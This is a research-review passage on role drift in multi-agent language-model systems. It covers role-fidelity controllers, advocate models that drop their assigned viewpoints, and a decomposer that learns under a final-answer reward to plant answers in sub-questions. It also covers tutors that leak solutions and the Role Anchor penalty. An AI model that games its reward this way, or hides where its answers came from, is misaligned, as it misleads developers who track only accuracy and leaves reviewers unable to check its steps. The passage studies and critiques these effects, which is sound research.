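The best of the older methods was the fixed workflow, which sets who speaks when, as in MetaGPT. It controls the order of messages but not their content, so a verifier can still write a plan on its turn. The role field improved on prompts alone by only five or six points, a smaller effect than GPT-4o showed when it had to state its identity in hotel and car negotiations. That makes sense, since a verifier that starts planning may still identify itself as the verifier.

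With role prompts alone, the share of messages in role fell from 72.6% to 69.7% when the ten agents ran on different models, and to 67.4% when the team grew to twelve. Mixing models and adding agents each seem to make roles slightly harder to keep. With the controller, the share rose instead, though it slipped to 91.4% with sixteen agents.

The controller also helped when the researchers deliberately caused confusion by asking an agent to do another agent's job, sending a correct result through an agent with no authority to act on it, or changing an earlier decision. Agents succeeded in 68% to 72% of these tasks with the controller, 55% to 59% with the fixed workflow, and 40% to 44% with role prompts alone.

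Its lead in role fidelity is less informative than its lead in task success. Average energy fell from 0.41 with prompts alone to 0.11, but the controller calculates energy to decide how to change a message, so a low score afterwards partly confirms that the rewriting worked as designed. An automated judge, which uses fixed criteria to decide whether a message is in role, is more independent. But it may score messages that announce their role, such as "I will check whether", above ones that simply do the job. The single agent's score is a reason for caution about the judge. That agent has no colleagues whose work it could take over, yet it scored within two points of the twelve agents with role prompts.

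Task success doesn't depend on either measure, and on EntCollabBench the controller raised it nearly ten points above the fixed workflow. In the team of twelve, the controller also resolved 44.2% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36.4% for the fixed workflow. If these results hold up, they are the best evidence that keeping agents to their jobs improves the work, at least where the tasks include permissions and approvals.

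But several of the published numbers are hard to reconcile. With role prompts alone, the twelve agents made an average of 12.4 model calls per task, so each agent spoke about once and had little opportunity to drift. The controller reportedly rewrites every message, which should roughly double the number of calls, but teams with the controller averaged only 15.2. The teams with role prompts also generated 116,000 tokens per task, or more than 9,000 per call, although the settings limit each message to 512 tokens. Some of these figures must be mislabelled, or they include something that Maliha and colleagues don't mention.

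The experiment without the rewriting step is just as puzzling. The controller then detects overstepping but has no described way to correct it, so about as many messages should stay in role as with role prompts alone. Yet 82.9% did, compared with 67.4%. Perhaps that version blocked overstepping messages or warned the agents about them, in which case much of the benefit might come without rewriting.

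When the software rewrote only messages with an energy above 0.50, about a quarter of the total, 85.1% of messages were in role and 71.3% of tasks succeeded, roughly half the gain over the fixed workflow on both measures. With a threshold of 0.20, it rewrote 72.6% of messages and kept most of the gain. But in-role messages in the pilot had an average energy of 0.36, so many of the messages it rewrote must already have been in role.

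*Maat* (2026) uses fixed rules instead of a judge model to check an agent's output against declared role boundaries. This should give the same verdict every time, but it only works for boundaries that a developer can write down precisely. *Maat*'s public tests of this check are still limited.

### Advocates who change their minds

Some specialists have to maintain a viewpoint rather than complete a task. *When Roles Fail* (Dietrich, 2026) studies a system that grades political statements by combining scores from a critical, a balanced and a charitable advocate. The system relies on their disagreement, so an advocate that abandons its viewpoint leaves that viewpoint unrepresented, even if its analysis is excellent.

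Each advocate assessed 30 statements five times, with a fact-check report in its prompt. Mistral Large then classified each text by its attitude to the statement. Gemini 2.5 Flash was critical in 80% of its texts, and GPT-5.2 was balanced in 89%. Of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 150 texts, 46% were critical, 44% were balanced and only 10% were charitable.

The 10% is not a fair measure of how well Claude follows a role, because its prompt also said that the fact-check always takes precedence. Claude was therefore following its prompt when it did not defend a statement that the report contradicted. Dietrich then wrote a second prompt that asked the advocate to look for a valid core or an understandable intention even in a statement that the facts contradict. With this prompt, Claude was charitable in 39% of its texts. Mistral Large was charitable in 67% in the same role, but it was also the classifier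 and may have recognised its own idea of charity more easily.

Claude's results with the second prompt depended strongly on how it rated the facts:

| Claude's rating of the statement's facts | Share of texts that were charitable |
|---|---|
| Verified or largely plausible | 100% |
| Opinion or impossible to verify | 51% |
| Selectively distorted | 0% |

Dietrich's evidence is too weak to support his view that no prompt can change the zero. He tried two prompts, and Mistral Large stayed charitable in 31% of the English texts where it gave the same low rating. The advocate also supplies the rating, and an advocate that has already turned against a statement will probably rate its facts lower too. The low rating may therefore be another symptom of the lost role rather than its cause.

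Comparing fact-checkers gives some evidence that their reports affect how often the advocate writes a charitable text. For German statements, Perplexity's reports listed 2.5 contradictions on average and Gemini's listed 1.3. With Claude as the advocate, 33% of texts were charitable when Perplexity was the fact-checker and 48% when Gemini was. But in English the difference went slightly the other way and could be due to chance. With Mistral Large as the advocate, the choice of fact-checker made no clear difference in either language.

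In a separate test, Gemini as the critical advocate stayed critical in 78% of the texts where it found the facts selectively distorted, but in none of the 56 where it rated the statement neutral or better. The defending advocate also kept to its role 0% of the time when the facts were against it, so the results show no difference in how hard supporting and contradicting evidence are to set aside. Dietrich argues that contradicting evidence is harder to set aside, and likens this to Karl Popper's view that one counterexample can refute a theory while no number of confirmations can prove it. But he compares the two advocates on the same distorted statements, where the facts help the critic and hurt the defender, rather than comparing a defender faced with bad facts to a critic faced with good ones.

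The models also failed in different ways. Under the second prompt in English, about 62% of Claude's texts that weren't charitable were critical, compared with 31% of Mistral Large's, most of which were balanced. A balanced text from the charitable advocate weakens that side of the debate, while a critical one gives the other side a second vote. A reader who sees only the combined grade would mistake that second vote for agreement.

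## Can an agent that splits up a question be kept from answering it?

Fine-tuning reduced overstepping by ChatDev's two executives, but training can also increase it if developers reward a team only for its final result. If a decomposer, which should only split the question, gets more final answers right by doing some of its solver's work, such a reward will push it to do so, causing training-induced role drift.

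### Answers hidden in the sub-questions

Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026), in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, trained such a pair, a decomposer and a solver, on questions that take several facts to answer. The decomposer ran on Qwen2.5 7B and the solver on Qwen2.5 0.5B, which is about one fourteenth the size. The decomposer read the question and some supporting passages, then wrote two to four sub-questions in a single reply. The solver answered them in order, and its last answer counted as the team's.

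Later sub-questions usually depend on earlier answers, so the decomposer has to use placeholders such as "#1", which stands for the answer to the first sub-question. The role prompt includes an example about the country where Mount Everest lies. The recommended sub-question asks for "the population of #1". The prompt labels the same question with "Nepal" filled in as a bad example, because finding the country is the solver's job.

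During training, the pair tried each question four times, and attempts that scored above the average of the four became more likely. Suppose the decomposer uses placeholders in three attempts and the solver gets lost, but in the fourth the decomposer names the country and the solver answers correctly. If a right answer scores one point and a wrong answer none, the average is 0.25 and only the fourth attempt is above it. Training therefore makes the decomposer more likely to name the country, even though its role prompt forbids this.

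One test question asks which other county borders the county where Imperial is located. The decomposer's first sub-question is where Imperial, Texas is, and its third is "Which other county does Pecos County, Texas share a border with?" Pecos County is the answer to the first sub-question, and the decomposer evidently got it from the passages. It should have written "#1" instead of the county's name. Because it didn't, the solver's answer to the first sub-question no longer matters.

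Accuracy rose from 0.24 to 0.55 over ten passes through the training questions, while the share of sub-questions with a planted answer rose from 14% to 60%. Most of the planting appeared suddenly, when the rate tripled within a single pass after the fourth. The rate increased in all three training runs, by a factor of two to five. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have thought the system was learning well.

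Cao and colleagues describe the solver as reduced to copying, but in their own example it still has to find the final answer, Crockett County, which appears in none of the sub-questions. The decomposer did only the first half of the solver's work. The reported 60% evidently includes cases like this, where a sub-question gives away only an intermediate answer, and Cao and colleagues don't report how many sub-questions gave away the final one.

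### A reader that stops following the passage

In the second experiment, one agent turned a yes-or-no question into a search query, a conventional search program found a passage in Wikipedia, and a second agent, the reader, answered from that passage. Both agents ran on Qwen2.5 3B. To test the reader, Cao and colleagues altered the passages so that they implied the opposite answer. For example, Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo are both in California, but the altered text puts Mount Diablo in Nevada. A reader that follows the passage should answer no when asked whether the two are in the same state.

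Before training with the final-answer reward, the reader gave the answer implied by the altered passage 86% of the time. After training, it did so 54% of the time, although its accuracy on the unaltered passages had improved. The search program sometimes finds a bad passage, so a reader that ignores it can be right more often.

The researchers conclude that the reader had switched to answering from memory. The results clearly show that it paid less attention to the passage, but guessing would explain them about as well as memory would. A reader that knew the true answers and ignored the passages would fail the altered test nearly every time, because the expected answers on that test are the opposite of the truth. Guessing would produce a score near one half. The trained reader's ordinary accuracy was only 0.447, which is below chance, presumably because it often declined to answer, as its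 role prompt allows. Some of the improvement may have come from declining less often.

### Role Anchor

To prevent the drift, Cao and colleagues added a penalty called Role Anchor to the training. It relies on the fact that a role prompt changes the probabilities of a model's next token. They compare these probabilities with the ones that the same model produces under a neutral prompt. For the decomposer, the neutral prompt still asks for sub-questions with placeholders but leaves out the warning against writing answers. The role utility of a token v is the logarithm of the ratio:

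u(v) = ln [ p(v, with the role prompt) / p(v, with the neutral prompt) ]

A positive value means that the role prompt makes the token more likely. The researchers then subtract the average utility of the candidate tokens, for which they use the model's five most likely ones. They do the same for a frozen copy of the model from before the training. The penalty is the average squared difference between the two sets of centred utilities:

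penalty = average over the candidates of [centred u(v) now − centred u(v) before]²

Training then maximises the reward minus λ times this penalty, averaged over all positions in the text. A larger λ makes the anchor stronger.

Suppose the decomposer has written "Which other county does" and has only three candidates for the next token. The neutral prompt's probabilities stay the same during training, but the role prompt's effect weakens:

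| | "Pecos" | "the" | "#" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt, before and after | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Role prompt, before | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Role prompt, after | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Role utility, before | −0.92 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Role utility, after | −0.22 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Centred utility, before | −0.92 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Centred utility, after | −0.28 | −0.06 | 0.34 |
| Squared difference | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.33 |

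Before training, the utilities already average zero, so centring doesn't change them. After training, they average 0.06. The penalty is (0.40 + 0.00 + 0.33) / 3, or about 0.24. The role prompt still favours the placeholder over the county's name, but much less than before, and the penalty measures that decrease.

Centring matters when training changes what the model does by default. Suppose the neutral probabilities become 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the role prompt still shifts the three tokens by the same relative factors as before. The probabilities under the role prompt are then about 0.05, 0.18 and 0.77. All three utilities have fallen by 0.49, only because probabilities must add up to 1. The penalty would again be 0.24 without centring, although the role prompt has the same effect as before. Centring makes the penalty zero, so it doesn't stop the model from improving at its task.

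This freedom also leaves a gap. The anchor preserves the difference between two prompts, so it doesn't penalise a habit that grows equally under both. Before training, the decomposer planted answers in 13% of its sub-questions with the role prompt and 21% with the neutral one. If planting were a single yes-or-no choice, rates of 60% and 73% would represent the same relative effect and incur no penalty. Planting did not grow this way in the experiment, but the formula allows it.

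The method also depends on the quality of the original role prompt. Cao and colleagues recommend checking before training that the prompt improves behaviour, and rewriting it if it does not. The anchor can only preserve the prompt's original effect, and even with a good prompt, this decomposer still planted in about one sub-question in seven. Developers also need to be able to train the model and read its token probabilities, so they can't use the anchor on a model they rent through an ordinary interface.

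### What the anchor saved and what it cost

| Decomposer and solver | Before training | Final-answer reward only | With Role Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.240 | 0.550 | 0.297 |
| Sub-questions with a planted answer | 14% | 60% | 14% |
| Accuracy when the passages are removed | Not given | 0.050 | 0.080 |

With the anchor, planting stayed at the same level as before training. This is fairly strong evidence that the method works, because the penalty isn't based on detecting planted answers, whereas Zhou and colleagues trained ChatDev's agents directly on their role clarity score. A search for names can still miss answers that the decomposer gives away by description, such as "the county around Fort Stockton".

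Most of the gain in accuracy disappeared too. On the average figures, training added 0.310 without the anchor and 0.057 with it, so 0.253 of the 0.310 was lost, or 82%. Cao and colleagues report 86%, with a margin of 19 points, because they average the loss over the three training runs. Averaging percentages gives a different result when some runs gain more than others. The individual runs in this table are invented, but they match the published averages:

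| Run | Gain without the anchor | Gain with the anchor | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.21 | −0.01 | 105% |
| B | 0.31 | 0.05 | 84% |
| C | 0.41 | 0.13 | 68% |
| Average | 0.31 | 0.057 | 86% |

The 86% gives runs A and C equal weight, although run A had only half as much accuracy to lose. The 82% weights each run by the size of its gain. With three runs and 200 test questions, the four-point difference is unimportant. The 19-point margin matters more because it is larger than the 14% of the gain that remained, so the experiment doesn't establish that the anchored pair learned anything.

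Cao and colleagues use the lost gain to measure how much improvement came from breaking roles. That works only if the anchor blocks only the shortcut. The anchor could also have prevented legitimate improvements, such as clearer sub-questions that a small solver can answer more easily, if learning to write them changed the role prompt's effect.

Their analysis of the model's weights doesn't settle this. Without the anchor, the weight changes from one training pass to the next pointed in a fairly consistent direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.36. With the anchor, the changes were almost unrelated, at 0.07, and no longer pointed toward the shortcut. The researchers conclude that the anchor redirects learning instead of suppressing it, but a decomposer with nothing consistent left to learn would produce the same numbers.

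The anchor lowered the reader's accuracy much less, from 0.447 to 0.380. The reader followed altered passages in 87% of cases with the anchor and 59% without it. (The 54% is a different reading from the same experiment.) In a separate comparison of anchor strengths, a weak anchor appeared to raise accuracy from 0.34 to 0.41. This is hard to accept as a benefit, since accuracy without any anchor was 0.447 in the main results.

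### Is the weak solver to blame?

Cao and colleagues deliberately chose a very weak solver, arguing that developers often pair a capable planner with a cheaper model and that a large gap in ability would make the drift easier to see. A 0.5B model often can't answer a sub-question with a placeholder in it, so planting is rewarded immediately. The 60% therefore indicates what a final-answer reward can do under strong pressure. It is a poor estimate for two equally capable models, or for current models, which are far larger than both models in the study.

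Research on tutoring comes close to testing a stronger solver. A tutor, like a decomposer, should help someone else find an answer without giving it. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina et al., 2025) trained a 7B tutor with a student simulated by Llama 3.1 8B, a model of about the same size. The reward was the student's success at the maths problem after the conversation. Some versions subtracted a penalty λ if judge models found that the tutor had given away the solution or been unhelpful.

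| Tutor | Rise in the student's success rate, in points | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Rewarded only for the student's success | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| With a penalty of 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| With a penalty of 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| With a penalty of 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

So the drift doesn't require a weak partner. Some tutors even gave the solution away as a question, by reducing the problem to something like "2+3=?", which is close to what the decomposer did. But with a penalty of 1.25 to discourage this, the tutor kept about 71% of the improvement that unrestricted training had brought, whereas the anchored decomposer kept 18%. A capable student can make use of a hint, which may be why honest tutoring still worked. The penalties also differ, since the tutor's judges checked directly for the forbidden behaviour.

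A stronger solver would reduce the benefit of planting, but that may not be enough to stop it. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) removed the benefit of giving away the solution by testing the student on a new variant of the problem, with all the tutor's messages hidden. A 4B tutor trained only on the reward from this test still handed over the solution in 61% of conversations. The reward gave it no incentive to hand over the solution or to withhold it. When a fixed penalty was added for handing over the solution or making a factual mistake, the rate fell to 31%, and the student learned about as much. Each version was trained only once, so the exact rates are uncertain.

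The largest tutor, a 27B model, handed over the solution in 9% of conversations both before and after training with the penalty. Macina and colleagues did not train a 27B tutor without the penalty, so the unchanged rate doesn't show that larger models resist the pressure to hand over the solution.

There is some evidence that a much larger model can do its helpers' work. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a report on a model with about a trillion parameters, describes an orchestrator that divides a task among sub-agents. The orchestrator can fall into what the report calls serial collapse, in which it stops using the sub-agents and works alone. Its developers trained only the orchestrator, kept the sub-agents fixed, and added two terms to the reward for the result:

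reward = λ₁ × (creating sub-agents) + λ₂ × (sub-tasks finished) + result

The second term is there because an orchestrator that earns points for creating sub-agents may create many without dividing the task usefully. The developers reduced both weights to zero during training, so that eventually only the result counted. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of such methods, the orchestrator can return to working alone as the extra rewards fade, and developers should withdraw them in stages.

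The Kimi developers also limited the number of steps in a way that favours delegation. When several sub-agents work at once, only the one that takes the most steps counts toward the limit. If three of them take 4, 5 and 12 steps, the stage counts as 12 steps plus the orchestrator's own, so an orchestrator that did everything itself would reach the limit sooner. The report doesn't state how often serial collapse occurred, but an orchestrator that works alone is easier to spot than one that plants an answer, because planting an answer looks like delegation.

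The agent working under the planner can also abandon its role. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) studied a trained pair in which one agent plans and the other reasons through the steps. The reasoning agent often gave empty replies and left the work to the planner, and the final answers were wrong. Prompts that discouraged empty replies helped only a little.

### What a tree of short calls avoids

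HCH is a thought experiment in which a person consults copies of himself, who can consult further copies. Nobody in it has a long conversation with a partner. Ought, a research organisation, tried to put the same idea into practice and describes it in *Factored Cognition*. Each contributor has about 15 minutes, sees little beyond their own question, and doesn't know the larger task. For a language model, this would mean a short, fresh call with its own role prompt and a single sub-question.

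Several of the failures in role-playing frameworks can occur only when an agent has more room than that. No study has counted all of these failures in a tree of this kind, so the table is an inference from how each failure works.

| Failure | In a tree of short, fresh calls |
|---|---|
| Persona drift | Has little time to develop, because every call begins with the role prompt |
| Courtesy loop | Can't form if each agent returns one answer and stops |
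| Role flipping | A solver gets no later turn in which to give orders, though it can return a question |
| Echoing | Doesn't arise while all agents work for the same person |
| Repeated instruction | Remains, since an agent can pass its question down unchanged |
| Flake reply | Remains, since a solver can return a promise that no later call will keep |
| Role overstepping | Remains, since a decomposer can answer the question it received |
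| Training-induced role drift | Remains wherever developers reward only the final answer |

A repeated instruction could do more damage in a tree than in a dialogue. If an agent is asked what a caterer should charge and passes the same question to the next agent, which does the same, the tree grows deeper without making progress until it reaches its depth limit.

Overstepping doesn't depend on long conversations either. The decomposer in the Imperial example wrote all its sub-questions in one reply, with no prior dialogue, and put answers in them even before training. A chat model still tends to answer "user" messages in a fresh call. A tree can also include long conversations, as in a variant called strong HCH, where a person can return to a copy he consulted earlier and continue where they left off.

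Restricting what the decomposer sees might do more, since it can't copy answers from passages it never receives. When Cao and colleagues removed the passages, accuracy fell to 0.05, so the planted answers must have come mostly from the text rather than the model's memory. But they removed the passages for the whole team, so the experiment doesn't show how well the pair would work if only the solver could read them. A larger model might also know from its training that Imperial is in Pecos County.

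### Learning to split by imitation

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to train something like HCH without the final-answer reward. In this method, iterated amplification, a person H splits a question, copies of a model X answer the parts, and H combines the answers. X then learns to predict the combined answer. As X improves, so do the combined answers it learns from. A second model, H′, learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers, so that H doesn't have to do it every time.

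H′ is trained to write the sub-question that H would have written, and it gets no reward for a correct final answer. If H writes "#1", naming Pecos County counts as an error even when it helps the solver. H′ is also never given the whole text that a question is about. The method therefore removes the incentive to plant answers and much of the opportunity to do so.

The experiments don't test this protection, though. Christiano and colleagues used five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and replaced H with a hand-written algorithm that always split the question correctly. A small model learned those splits from tens of thousands of examples and had no chat training to overcome. Human demonstrators would sometimes put an answer into a sub-question for convenience, and H′ would learn to do the same.

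An alternative to imitation is to supervise the outcome. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) contrasts this with supervising the process, where each component learns to do its own job well. It concedes that training the whole system on a single measure will almost always improve that measure, but warns that this "messes with the meaning of the components" until nobody can interpret them separately. The decomposer experiment showed the effect Ought predicted. The pair that did not keep its roles answered 55% of questions correctly, compared with 30% for the pair that did.

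*Solving Math Word Problems with Process-based and Outcome-based Feedback*, an older comparison on school maths problems, suggests the same for a single model. It found that rewarding only the result produced about as many correct final answers as supervising the steps, but that correct reasoning required feedback on the steps.

Ought hoped that an advanced system could protect its own structure. One component would propose changes, and another would reject any that left a component without a clear role. This rule would have blocked the decomposer's training if the evaluator had noticed the decomposer planting answers. But developers would have to accept a lower score. Ought also acknowledges that the idea assumes a fairly sharp line between components with and without a clear role.

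### When a direct answer is no fault

HCH doesn't separate splitting a question from answering it, and some of Hugh's copies have to answer outright, or the splitting would never end. Iterated amplification also starts with direct answers. At first X answers at random, so the only useful answers are those that H can give without help, and X learns these before anything harder. On this view, a decomposer that already knows where Imperial is and asks only about Pecos County's neighbours is behaving sensibly. This was a fault in the experiment because splitting and answering were assigned to different models.

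A planted answer therefore does harm only if the design depends on keeping the splitting of a question separate from the answering. Cao and colleagues give three reasons it might: the work can be done in parallel, the solvers can be cheap to run, and someone can check the steps.

Parallel work is the weakest reason in their example. The decomposer can't send a sub-question that contains "#1" until the first one has been answered, but it can immediately send one that names Pecos County. Planting would slow the work only if the decomposer spent a long time finding answers that several solvers could have found in parallel.

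The argument about cost depends on which model reads the passages. A large decomposer saves money if it leaves all the reading to small solvers. This decomposer had already read the passages, so noting the county added almost no expense. In a tree over thousands of documents, a decomposer that always tried to find the answers itself would lose the savings.

The strongest reason to keep the decomposer from answering is that it makes the steps checkable. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* found that when models answer separate sub-questions, their stated reasoning reflects how they reached the answer more closely than ordinary step-by-step reasoning does. That benefit depends on the answer actually coming from the sub-questions. When the decomposer writes "Pecos County" itself, no recorded step explains where the name came from.

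This matters a great deal while the tree is producing the answers that X learns from. Iterated amplification is meant for questions that no person can answer or judge alone, so people can check only the individual steps. If the decomposer had inserted the wrong county, the solver could still have correctly named one of that county's neighbours. The last step would then look sound, and a reviewer would find the mistake only by comparing the inserted name with the solver's unused answer to the first sub-question. This matters less once iterated amplification has finished, because Christiano and colleagues then discard the decomposition, and the trained model may reach its answers in an entirely different way.
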